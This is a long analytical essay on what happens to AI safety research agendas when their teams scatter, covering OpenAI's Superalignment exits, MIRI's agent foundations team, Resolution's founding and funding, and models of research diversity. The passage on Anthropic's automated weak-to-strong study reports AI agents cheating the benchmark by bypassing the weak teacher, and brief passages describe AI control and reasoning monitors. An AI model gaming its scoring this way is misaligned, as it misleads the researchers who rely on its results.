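OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to that. One of these people said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The team instead got a share of the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more.

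Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Most said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was back within days, but Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said that the shortage went back to the team's first days, that the company had never given the work the priority it had advertised, and that the boardroom fight only made things worse.

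OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean that the company would put much more weight on testing the models it was developing than on theory about making later ones safe. On that reading, the dispute was about what counts as useful safety research as well as about budgets. OpenAI told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was moving them to other work.

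### Where the researchers went

Several well-known people left OpenAI over the next few months, and most of those whose next jobs are public chose Anthropic.

| Person | Role at OpenAI | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-led Superalignment | Co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 |
| Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment | Joined Anthropic in May 2024 and still publishes there |
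| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper | Joined Anthropic and still publishes there |
| Collin Burns | First author of the weak-to-strong paper | Joined Anthropic in December 2024; briefly chosen to lead CAISI in 2026 |
| John Schulman | Co-founded OpenAI | Joined Anthropic in August 2024, then moved to Thinking Machines |
| Bowen Baker and Leo Gao | Co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper | Stayed, and were publishing from OpenAI in 2025 |

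John Schulman said he left OpenAI for Anthropic to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. Data Center Dynamics quoted him as hoping to find "new perspectives" at Anthropic, which is a reason to expect a newcomer's agenda to change, but he left before anyone could see whether his did. *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic* reports that he went to Thinking Machines, another AI company, for an opportunity he found "extremely compelling".

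Burns' career shows that working for a rival can close off other jobs. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department replaced him as its choice to direct CAISI. MeriTalk relayed a Washington Post report that the government removed him after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) gives a milder account, in which Burns was still completing the paperwork when the department decided on Chris Fall. Either way, one of the people who knew most about weak-to-strong generalization did not get to shape the government's research.

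### Whether the work continued

The Superalignment team's agenda continued at Anthropic. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike and Kirchner, published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which combined the 2023 weak-to-strong experiment with the team's larger aim of automating alignment research. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem and let them propose methods, run experiments and share results, scoring them by how much of the performance gap they recovered (PGR). Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The AI agents recovered 97% in five more days, for about $18,000.

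That figure comes from the dataset the agents had been working on. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics but only 47% on code. One of the agents' ideas made no statistically significant difference when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system. The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the large model pick that answer. The researchers disqualified such entries.

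A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, moved further towards the original plan. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. People with AI safety experience proposed methods for seven of the ten, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. The paper cites the Superalignment plan as a reason to study automation.

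This meets two of the three conditions for carriage, because the work appeared after Leike and Kirchner moved and kept both the question and the scoring method. The third, that Anthropic would have ignored the problem without them, is less clear. The 2023 paper and its code were public, the company already had people working on how to supervise more capable models, and any developer of AI agents would want to try those agents on its own research. Neither of the April study's two lead authors had worked on the OpenAI paper. That fits the history of the émigré chemists, whose subjects grew mainly through newcomers, although here the newcomers arrived within two years instead of twenty.

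OpenAI kept some of the team's members, but it is less clear that it kept their agenda. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported that some former members had moved to groups where they could work on similar projects. In 2025 Baker and Gao helped write a paper on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Such monitoring is also a way to supervise a capable model with a weaker one, but it is meant to detect bad behaviour, while weak-to-strong training is meant to produce good answers from bad labels.

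Researchers outside both companies also took up the experiment. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a large model can outperform its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Its proofs also support the earlier finding that training a model too much on a weak teacher's labels harms it.

The Superalignment team had tried to encourage outside work of this kind through a $10 million grant programme for alignment research, which it opened in December 2023. Such grants can keep research on a subject going after the team behind them has gone, but a theorist could work on weak-to-strong training without one, so outside papers do not prove that the programme succeeded. OpenAI later committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, the fund that AISI runs with partners. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on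 AI alignment* describes this as support for independent approaches, some of them conceptual, so the commitment is weak evidence of what became of one team's agenda.

### People who left one at a time

The most widely quoted figure for OpenAI's losses comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024. He estimated that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. He was a critic of the company and no longer had inside access. A spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI was proud of its safety record, but did not offer a different number.

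Kokotajlo's estimate is also hard to reconcile with Kahn's report that Superalignment alone still had about 25 members after its leaders resigned in May. Perhaps Kokotajlo used a narrower definition of AGI safety and left out some of the team's engineers. People could easily disagree about who counted, so "nearly half" is a rough description at best.

Kokotajlo was probably more accurate about how people left. He told Goldman that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up". Amodei's group, by contrast, had left with a joint plan and could divide up the work of building a company. Somebody who leaves alone has to recruit colleagues before founding anything, and may find it much easier to take a job where former colleagues already work. Kokotajlo did found a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, but that work needs few staff and no large models.

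Only one member of the AGI Readiness team founded a new organisation. Miles Brundage left in October 2024 and launched AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies, in January 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI's founding framework, which has 47 co-authors besides Brundage and sets out four levels of assurance that an audit could provide. Brundage seems to be pursuing a narrower version of his old team's agenda, since audits are only one part of preparing for highly capable AI.

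The seven members of Mission Alignment did not leave together when OpenAI moved them to other teams in February 2026. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) describes the move as part of a wider effort to spread such work across research and product teams. No rival would have wanted to hire people to promote OpenAI's mission, so they had much less reason to leave as a group than the Superalignment researchers did.

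### What stops people from taking their work along

As with the debate experiments at DeepMind, part of the weak-to-strong work depended on private material. Burns and colleagues released their code, but they ran the chatbot-preference experiment, where their methods did worst, on private data from ChatGPT. Leike and Kirchner could not use those data at Anthropic. For the 2026 study, their team used public preference data and two small models that anyone can download. This makes the study easier to repeat, but nobody can compare its 23% baseline directly with OpenAI's 10%.

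Unpublished results also stay with the company, and they may have become more common. Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced which research on AI risks the company published.

Another barrier was OpenAI's threat to take back former employees' equity if they criticised the company. Kahn reports that they could also lose it for acknowledging that the clause existed or for refusing to sign the exit agreement. Altman replied that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never enforced it.

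Such terms let researchers study weak-to-strong generalization at Anthropic but made it risky to tell a new employer or funder why the work had gone badly at OpenAI, which a successor would want to know before trying again. They also affect the historical record, because Kahn's sources spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs, their equity or both. Outsiders therefore know about the dispute over computing power largely from people they can't identify.

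For researchers who leave a company, access to the newest models is the most expensive thing to replace. Anthropic built its own models, and raised another $580 million in 2022 partly to do so. ARC avoided the need for access by choosing theoretical work. METR negotiates with the companies. It accepts free use of their models but no money from them, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. An evaluator in this position could lose access if the companies it assesses disliked its findings.

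Brundage's organisation argues that credible audits need deep and secure access to information that companies keep private. A pilot involving Google DeepMind showed one way to provide this access, by letting an outside evaluator test a model without Google seeing the questions. An Illinois law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from 2028. If the law works, founders of evaluation groups may be able to rely less on voluntary agreements, but it would do little for someone who wants to train a large model in a new way.

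People who join a rival get access to models and computing power as soon as they arrive, but lose it if they move on. Joe Benton, who co-wrote Anthropic's April 2026 study, now works at METR, where he has only the access that the companies agree to give.

### Do spinouts come from disagreement?

Steven Klepper and Peter Thompson argued in 2010 that employees typically start new firms because they disagree with their employer about what it should do. If this holds for AI safety, we would expect founders to have disagreed with their employer over strategy before they left, and their new organisations to do something the old one had declined to do.

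Anthropic is a fairly good example of researchers leaving a company to found a new one. *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) traced the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion, which had created tension between research and commercial interests. Dario Amodei later gave a similar explanation, and NDTV reported that he left over differences in vision and approach.

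OpenAI's announcement at the time was much friendlier. In it, Altman said he looked forward to working with the founders for years, and Amodei told colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe AI. But OpenAI also wrote that the new project would probably focus "less on product development and more on research", and that OpenAI itself would integrate research, product and safety more closely. So the two groups differed over strategy even in the friendly version. Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts, since OpenAI wanted to avoid looking divided and Anthropic needed to show investors and recruits how it differed. Whatever the disagreement was, it can't have been a lasting objection to products, because Anthropic now sells its models and competes directly with OpenAI.

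ARC and METR are weaker examples of organisations founded over a disagreement. Christiano moved from OpenAI, which trained large models, to ARC, a nonprofit that did theory, and he could have preferred theory without thinking OpenAI was wrong. OpenAI has since put him on its nonprofit's board, which it would have been less likely to do after a bitter break. METR began as a project within ARC. Theorists and people who test commercial models need different staff and different relations with companies, which is reason enough for the two to separate.

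The 2024 departures are the hardest to explain with the theory. Leike disagreed with OpenAI in public, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and then took a job. Sutskever founded a company, but Fortune (2024) took his parting statement to mean that he was not leaving over safety. He had voted to dismiss the chief executive six months earlier, so he may well have disagreed with the company and chosen not to say so again.

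What somebody does after leaving a company over a disagreement depends partly on whether an acceptable employer already exists. In 2020 there was no other company for Amodei's group to join that trained very large language models and had been founded mainly for safety. They started one, Anthropic, which Leike was able to join in 2024.

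## When an agenda loses its employer: funders and the search for a new home

Leike could move to Anthropic because it already wanted the kind of work he did. The members of MIRI's Agent Foundations team had no such employer when they left in June 2024, and they relied mostly on small grants and donations for the next two years. Resolution, which also does mathematical work that may take years to produce useful results, had a $160 million grant within months of its launch in June 2026.

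### The problem of trusting a successor

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it takes for a system to reason and act inside the world it is reasoning about. An AI system is part of its world, is too small to contain a full model of it, and may be able to rewrite its own program. Ordinary decision theory instead treats the decision-maker as separate from the problem, as a chess player is separate from the board.

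Abram Demski, one of the MIRI team, works mainly on what he calls *tiling*. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) describes this as the question of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve certain properties, such as safety. The name comes from how the property repeats from one version of the agent to the next, like tiles.

Suppose an AI system acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's proofs in advance, because the successor will find proofs that it could not have found itself. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the axioms prove safe really is safe. A result from 1955, Löb's theorem, stands in the way. For any consistent axioms $T$ that are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and any statement $P$,

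$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P.$$

Here $T \vdash P$ means that $P$ follows from the axioms, and $\Box P$ states that such a proof exists. So the system can prove "if there is a proof of $P$, then $P$ is true" only for statements it can already prove. It can still approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, but that successor could approve only an even weaker one, and the chain soon becomes useless.

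Garrabrant and others at MIRI got around part of this difficulty in 2016 with *logical induction*, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Demski hopes to find broader conditions under which one intelligence can trust another. People could also use those conditions to judge when they have good reason to trust an AI system they can't predict in detail.

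### Why MIRI stopped paying for the work

Agent foundations was MIRI's main focus from 2013 until 2017, when the institute turned to research that needed more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this newer research had largely failed. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the institute kept the Agent Foundations team at the same size but made no effort to expand it.

Two developments in 2023 changed the priorities of MIRI's leaders. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected, and politicians took the risk of human extinction more seriously than they had expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers that autumn, the median forecast put artificial general intelligence nine years away. The leaders concluded that an international agreement to halt progress towards superhuman AI was a better hope than alignment research.

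Soares and Yudkowsky also doubted that people could solve alignment even with more time. They thought humanity should first find ways to make people cleverer, then leave the problem to those people. MIRI's Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new strategy. She argued that the institute's strength was still research, and that it could use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory for safety standards.

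MIRI could have afforded to keep the team. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) reported just over two years of reserves, more than it had usually held before its fundraisers. It already handled donations for AI Impacts through fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement its leaders considered for the team and rejected. The decision puzzled some supporters, because a halt to AI development would give slow theoretical work the time it needed. Others thought the researchers would be better off without sponsors who had lost hope in them, and might now attract donors who disliked MIRI's politics.

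### Two years of small grants

When Demski wrote his post in August 2024, he had been out of work for a little over a month and had no grant. The decision about the team's future and then applications for money and jobs had taken up much of his research time that year. He asked readers to support him through Patreon, a website for regular donations. One commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level to make up a salary.

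Leaving MIRI gave Demski more freedom to publish. The institute had kept some of its research secret, and he wrote that this had left him somewhat burned out. He thought secrecy slowed research considerably because outsiders could not respond to the work.

A supporter, Mateusz Bagiński, created the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied for money on behalf of several former members. Its main source was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn makes many of his donations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who has long supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money, joined him as a donor in 2026. The fund's recommendations for agent foundations include these:

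| Recipient | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research led by Sam Eisenstat, formerly of the MIRI team | $103,000 | $593,000 | $500,000 |
| AFFINE | none | $244,000 | $203,000 |
| Dovetail, a separate agent foundations group | none | none | $1,019,000 |

The donors were evidently willing to pay for agent foundations, but they gave more to one former member of the MIRI team than to the network meant to help several. By 2026 they were giving most to Dovetail, which had not been part of that team. MIRI was one of the charities receiving the money for Eisenstat's research, so it did something close to what it had declined to do for the whole team, but for one researcher.

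The former colleagues continued to work together on separate funding, though for two years they had no shared employer or agreed leader. In December 2024, Garrabrant and Eisenstat co-wrote a paper with others on *factored space models*, which describe cause and effect at several levels of detail. It appeared six months after they left MIRI, so much of the work probably dates from their time there. Eisenstat has since developed *condensation*, a theory of when two systems that organise the same information efficiently will arrive at matching concepts. Demski has continued to write about trust between agents.

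### Timaeus and singular learning theory

Timaeus also began with little money. When its founders announced it in October 2023, it had a grant of $142,000, and they said they could use another $500,000 (*Announcing Timaeus*, van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023). Its research director, Daniel Murfet, was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne.

Murfet's speciality, singular learning theory, is the work of the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe. In a neural network, many different settings of the parameters produce exactly the same behaviour. The best settings therefore form a complicated shape with creases and crossings, called singularities, instead of a single point. The *learning coefficient* $\lambda$ measures how complex a solution is in this sense, and it is lower when more of the nearby settings work almost as well. After $n$ training examples, an idealised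 learner prefers the solution with the smallest value of

$$nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L$ is the average error per example. Suppose one solution has an error 0.01 lower than another but a learning coefficient 5 higher. The learner prefers the simpler solution at first, then switches to the more accurate one after about 4,200 examples.

Timaeus looks for sudden changes of this kind, or *phase transitions*, in real networks during training. If dangerous abilities or values form in such steps, developers might be able to notice and prevent them. Van Wingerden and his co-founders acknowledged that nobody yet knew how common phase transitions were, or whether they were the right thing to study for alignment. Real networks also don't learn exactly as the idealised learner does.

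### Why the founders of Resolution wanted a large organisation

Murfet gave up a tenured post to work at Timaeus full-time, and in June 2026 he and Irving founded Sequent with five others. According to Resolution's launch announcement, the others were Holness-Tofts and Pfau from AISI's alignment team, and Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus. Two weeks later they changed the name because, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, a friend and former colleague had launched a software verification company called Sequent about a month before them.

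They planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley, partly because they expected different kinds of theory to fill one another's gaps. Singular learning theory might show when to intervene in a model's training, but it can't show what behaviour to aim for. Methods such as debate could provide that target, but they may fail if training never reaches the honest strategies.

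The founders also had practical reasons for forming one large organisation. AI companies may refuse to share their newest models with groups that have poor security, and a large organisation can spread the expense of good security over many projects. Running AI systems as researchers would take a lot of money, which the founders thought one large organisation could raise more easily than several small ones. Each research director would report to Irving but choose their own staff and direction, to keep some of the independence of small teams.

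The founders argued for automation because coding agents, which had improved rapidly since late 2025, could now run experiments, and models had begun to settle open problems in mathematics. Theory would help people sort useful results from useless ones, since, in the founders' words, "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They were not confident that automation would work in time, because models still make mistakes, and mistakes of judgement are especially hard to catch.

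Resolution has since tested the idea on its own mathematics. Singular learning theory relies on a difficult theorem about *resolution of singularities*, which turns a shape with creases and crossings into a smooth one. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that one researcher worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan, then had agents write out the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This took about a week and $135,000 of AI use. Resolution is already using the result to extend the theory. A group as poor as AFFINE would have had to spend two thirds of its 2026 grants to do the same.

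### The $160 million grant

The founders had hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. Six weeks after their first conversation, Coefficient Giving agreed to give $160 million. In its announcement, Resolution divides the grant into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The guaranteed part is near the bottom of the founders' target range, but it is still more than 500 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for AFFINE in the same year.

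Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. The base funding includes a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers, so Resolution will have some influence over which outside work continues.

### The former MIRI researchers join Resolution

Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant joined Resolution in the months after its launch. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced that they would work with him and Kaarel Hänni in the spirit of the old MIRI team. The new team's first projects are on concepts, trust between agents, and the foundations of game theory. The work on concepts will build on condensation.

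This is one of the clearest examples of carriage in AI safety. Resolution's founders had already listed agent foundations among their interests, so Resolution might have done some work on it anyway. But few people know the subject well, and Resolution would have struggled to continue this line of research without the people who developed it.

The team hopes AI will speed up its research, though Gillen isn't sure how much it will help. He also worries that Resolution's work on automation might make AI systems more capable and so leave less time for alignment. His best guess is that Resolution will avoid this, but he wrote that joining doesn't mean the team endorses everything else the organisation does.

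### Why one group raised so much more

Timing probably explains much of the gap. The MIRI team lost its employer in the summer of 2024, when AI systems could do little to speed up mathematical research. Two years later AI could speed it up considerably, so the same amount of money could fund more theoretical work.

There was also more money to spend. Resolution's founders expected donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people made rich by Anthropic's IPO. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) says the next round of spending depends on two such IPOs. Coefficient Giving was already looking for ambitious projects and openly inviting founders to start them through *Project Tailwind*.

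Irving had a record that funders could assess without understanding the mathematics. He had led teams at DeepMind that built large language models, and AISI's alignment team had run a £30 million grant programme. Timaeus had published papers and software that other researchers could use. The MIRI team had a longer record of theoretical work, but some of its employer's research was secret and the people who had set it up no longer believed in the work. A donor who knew little about agent foundations could reasonably have taken that as a warning.

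The two groups also asked for money in different ways. Resolution had a chief scientist, a hiring plan and a budget. After leaving MIRI, the Agent Foundations researchers had not settled on a leader or a common agenda, and some of their supporters thought this was best because each person could follow the most promising idea. This may well have been better for the research, but nobody could have offered them a $100 million grant without an organisation to receive it.

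The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures support this explanation. In 2025 the fund recommended $593,000 for Eisenstat's research but at most $276,000 for all of Timaeus. If donors had preferred singular learning theory to agent foundations, we would expect Timaeus to have received the larger recommendation. The comparison is far from complete because Timaeus had other donors. Still, the enormous gap opened only after Timaeus staff joined people from AISI in a larger organisation.

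Funders' beliefs about the future also affect what they support. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor who gave $25,000 to a programme for basic research explained that some of the work had a low chance of success but could be critical if alignment turned out to be harder than he expected, or if there was more time before AGI. A donor certain that AGI would arrive in two years, or that simpler methods would be enough, would have had much less reason to give.

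At a conference in August 2026, Yudkowsky said he thought that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of today's institutions or anything close to them. Irving strongly disagreed, according to the transcript by gustaf (2026). Yudkowsky's view supports spending MIRI's money on pursuing a halt, while Irving's supports building a large research organisation. A funder choosing between the two agendas is partly deciding which forecast to believe.

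### Whether the small grants were a fair judgement

Donors may give an agenda little money because it is unlikely to succeed. Soares and Yudkowsky had followed agent foundations for more than a decade and had no financial need to drop it. They probably knew its prospects better than any outside donor. Gillen writes that his team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that slowing its development is generally more important.

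Still, judging that research will take too long is different from judging that it is wrong. A theory that needs fifteen more years of work would probably come too late, by the median forecast in MIRI's 2023 poll. If AI made the researchers three times as productive, the work would take five years and might be finished in time. An agenda that was a poor choice in 2024 can therefore be a reasonable one in 2026, although many forecasters now also expect superintelligence sooner, which reduces the benefit of working faster.

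Coefficient Giving approved a grant to Resolution for a mixture of approaches, and it may have had no strong opinion on agent foundations. Resolution's research directors then decided how to use the money. A large grant to one organisation can sustain an unpopular agenda because the funder doesn't have to be convinced of every part. The move to Resolution therefore doesn't prove that the earlier donors were wrong.

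It also leaves several agendas dependent on one funder. If Coefficient Giving lost confidence in Resolution, researchers in agent foundations, singular learning theory and debate could lose their salaries at the same time. A single decision could not have done so much damage when they worked in separate places. MIRI's researchers have already been through this once, on a smaller scale.

### The groups that Resolution recruited from

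Resolution brought together researchers from several places, whereas those at FHI and OpenAI dispersed, but the groups they came from still lost staff. Three of the four members of Timaeus's original core team co-founded Resolution, and other Timaeus researchers joined them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed Timaeus as a recipient in its 2026 round, so Timaeus still existed separately in some form around that time, but it is hard to see how it could continue its old research programme without the people who ran it.

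AISI lost its chief scientist and several members of its alignment team, which ran a fund called The Alignment Project. As a government institute, AISI can hire replacements, but the loss could still affect outside researchers who depend on the fund, because they need someone at AISI who can judge their proposals. Donors such as OpenAI also had reason to care who would choose the projects.

Resolution's founders knew they might harm other groups. They wrote that the field had money it could not spend because it had too few experienced researchers to start new organisations, and that Resolution would be competing for the same people. They promised to publish most of their work quickly, share tools where security allowed, and encourage donors to support smaller groups.

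Junior researchers may lose more than the organisations do. Resolution did not plan to hire people who still needed a lot of mentoring, and its founders admitted that this could reduce opportunities for junior researchers. Evidence from German universities suggests they were right to worry, since students depended on good local scientists more than established researchers did. Gillen's team does intend to take on interns and junior researchers eventually.

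AFFINE has meanwhile turned to training. It has run a seminar for people who want to work on the least settled questions in alignment. It also asked for money to prepare more events, describing plans for another seminar, a longer fellowship and eventually a hub to support new research organisations. It received a $10,000 donation in response.

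## Does dispersal diversify research or fragment it?

When a group's members scatter, the field may gain or lose, depending partly on how many different approaches they pursue and partly on whether they keep learning from one another. These two things don't always go together.

### Variety, balance and disparity

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, argues that when ecologists, economists and energy planners measure diversity, they all mean some combination of the same three properties. *Variety* is the number of different types, *balance* is how even their shares are, and *disparity* is how much the types differ from one another. A habitat with twenty species of beetle has a lot of variety, but Stirling considers it less diverse than one with fewer species that include insects, reptiles and mammals.

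His formula combines all three:

$$D = \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

For alignment research, $p_i$ would be the share of researchers who work on approach $i$, and $d_{ij}$ the difference between approaches $i$ and $j$, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. If researchers split equally between two completely different approaches, $D$ is $1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If 90% work on one and 10% on the other, $D$ falls to 0.09. If they split equally among three approaches that differ from each other by only 0.1, $D$ is about 0.03, even though this field has the most approaches.

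The formula can't determine how different two approaches are. A theorist might see two debate protocols as very different, while someone who studies models' internal workings would classify both as debate. Stirling expects such disagreements and offers the formula as a way to find out how much they matter. According to van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, there is still no standard method for measuring the three properties together.

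Alignment research seems varied, but its researchers are spread very unevenly across agendas. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a great many agendas and estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people work on "iterative alignment", which means nudging a model towards better behaviour by adjusting its outputs. The estimate for unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge or abilities from a model, is 10 to 50. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, but their estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to close the gap. If a few people left a company's large training team for a small unlearning group, the field would become more diverse without anyone inventing a new approach.

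Stirling points out that anyone who diversifies on purpose has to put resources into options that look worse than the preferred one, and may lose economies of scale.

### Losing touch

Research fragments when groups lose the links through which they learn about, check and use each other's work. This can happen with or without a gain in diversity. Suppose twenty researchers at an institute all try to catch AI models lying by questioning them. The institute closes, and they all find other work in the field.

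| What the former members do | Does diversity rise? | Does the field fragment? |
|---|---|---|
| Half start studying models' internal workings, and everyone keeps reviewing one another's drafts | Yes | No |
| Half start studying models' internal workings, but their new employers forbid them to share unpublished results | Yes | Yes |
| All continue with questioning, at four companies that keep their results secret | No | Yes |
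| All continue with questioning, at four universities that hold a joint weekly seminar | No | No |

Someone who only counted organisations would see no difference between the four companies and the four universities.

Groups that were never together can also lack links. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly coauthor papers with their own side. The two communities come from different traditions and disagree about which harms deserve attention. Some ethicists think that talk of extinction draws money away from people whom AI already harms, while some engineers find the ethicists' recommendations too vague to build into a system. Both sides study how to understand opaque models, but one calls this "transparency" and the other "interpretability". Dispersal did not cause this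 divide, so anyone who measures fragmentation after a group closes needs to know how fragmented the field was before.

### The case for separate groups

Different employers allow and encourage different work. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving argues that safety research inside AI companies covers a fairly narrow range of strategies. Companies are the easiest place to do research that needs very large training runs or full access to the newest models, and people who do such research can come to believe it is the research that matters. He also blames cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink". Irving says he used to think this way at DeepMind, which makes his account more credible, although he wrote it when he was about to start a nonprofit. Since he doesn't think any single approach to alignment is very likely to work, he wants independent groups to try the strategies that companies neglect.

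AISI's work on *AI control* is an example. AI control is the study of how to get useful work from a model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm. When AISI began, no AI company had such safeguards, so its researchers had to simulate them and attack the simulations. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors for this purpose. They might well have done so without AISI, but AISI, as a government institute, was able to start before the companies had anything to test.

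Separate groups can also criticise each other. After FHI closed, Sandberg wrote that its intellectual failing, if it had one, was probably that its members developed a shared picture of the world and the future that needed more challenge. He hopes for more organisations like FHI that think differently from one another, and lists Cambridge's CSER and the Mimir Center among them. He thinks a close-knit organisation is the best place to develop substantial ideas, but he wants other organisations to question those ideas. Sandberg now works at Mimir, so he has an interest in small centres, but he had little reason to invent a flaw in an institute he loved.

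His remaining argument comes from ecology. A species with several separate populations can survive the loss of one because the others may recolonise the empty habitat. Research on digital minds survived the end of both Oxford institutes in much the same way, because Robert Long had already helped found Eleos AI.

A research agenda can survive as long as somebody elsewhere is doing the work. For the agenda to be criticized, other researchers must also be able to see the work and must not share all of its assumptions. Dispersal could therefore make an agenda much more likely to survive without improving it.

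### Dividing researchers between two approaches

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that researchers may do better by dividing up among different approaches, even when they agree on which is best. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists kept working on continental drift. Kitcher thinks this was good for geology, even if it was reasonable at the time to think the theory was wrong.

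Suppose ten researchers can work on approach A or approach B. A team of $n$ people succeeds with probability $0.6n/(n+2)$ on A and $0.3n/(n+2)$ on B. A team of any size is twice as likely to succeed on A, but on both approaches each extra person raises the probability by less than the one before.

If all ten work on A, their chance of success is $6/12$, or 0.50. If seven work on A and three on B, A has a chance of about 0.467 and B has 0.18. Provided the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

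$$1 - (1 - 0.467)(1 - 0.18) \approx 0.563.$$

No other split does better. The last three people on A raise its chance by only about three percentage points, whereas on B they raise the chance from zero to 18%.

However, no researcher who simply picks the better approach will choose B. Kitcher suggests that ambition may solve this problem. Suppose whoever makes an approach work wins a prize, and everyone working on that approach is equally likely to be that person. If all ten researchers work on A, each has a 5% chance of winning, while one who moves to B has a 10% chance. If we ignore the chance that both approaches work, researchers will keep moving until B has two or three, which is close to the best split. Selfish researchers can therefore serve the field better than those who all choose the approach the evidence favors.

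Kitcher's model assumes that people know the probabilities. He defends this as a tidied-up version of the rough judgements that scientists make anyway. Michael Weisberg, who has criticised Kitcher's model with Ryan Muldoon, prefers the one he describes in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, in which research approaches are points on a landscape that scientists don't know in advance. They learn how good an approach is only by exploring.

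Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. This is a bigger problem for alignment, where one team may declare success because its model passes every test and another may reject the result because there is no proof. If the people who award grants and jobs accept only one of these standards, ambition will draw researchers towards approaches that meet it, and may reduce diversity instead of increasing it.

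### Critical mass

In that example, the first person to work on B achieves the most. Real research may need several people before it produces results, and dispersal could then leave every group too small.

Kitcher also considers a case in which researchers gain by switching approaches together but not alone. Suppose ten researchers are choosing between approaches A and B, and everyone on a successful approach has an equal chance of the prize. A has a 60% chance of success with any team of four or more. B has a 5% chance with one person, 15% with two, 25% with three and 30% with four. When all ten work on A, each has a 6% chance of the prize. Anyone who leaves alone for B has only a 5% chance, so nobody leaves. But if two people leave together, each has a 7.5% chance, and the chance that at least one approach works rises from 60% to 66%.

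So several people may need to "jump ship together", as Kitcher puts it. He imagines laboratory directors who can take their whole staff with them. Amodei's group left OpenAI in roughly this way, but most of the safety researchers who left in 2024 did not. Losing critical mass is therefore a strong objection to scattering individuals, but a much weaker objection to moving a whole team.

How many people an agenda needs also depends on the kind of work. Three university researchers were enough to repair the main theorem on prover-estimator debate, but a group that wants to train large models needs engineers, security staff and a lot of money before it can run its first experiment.

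### Duplicated work and competition

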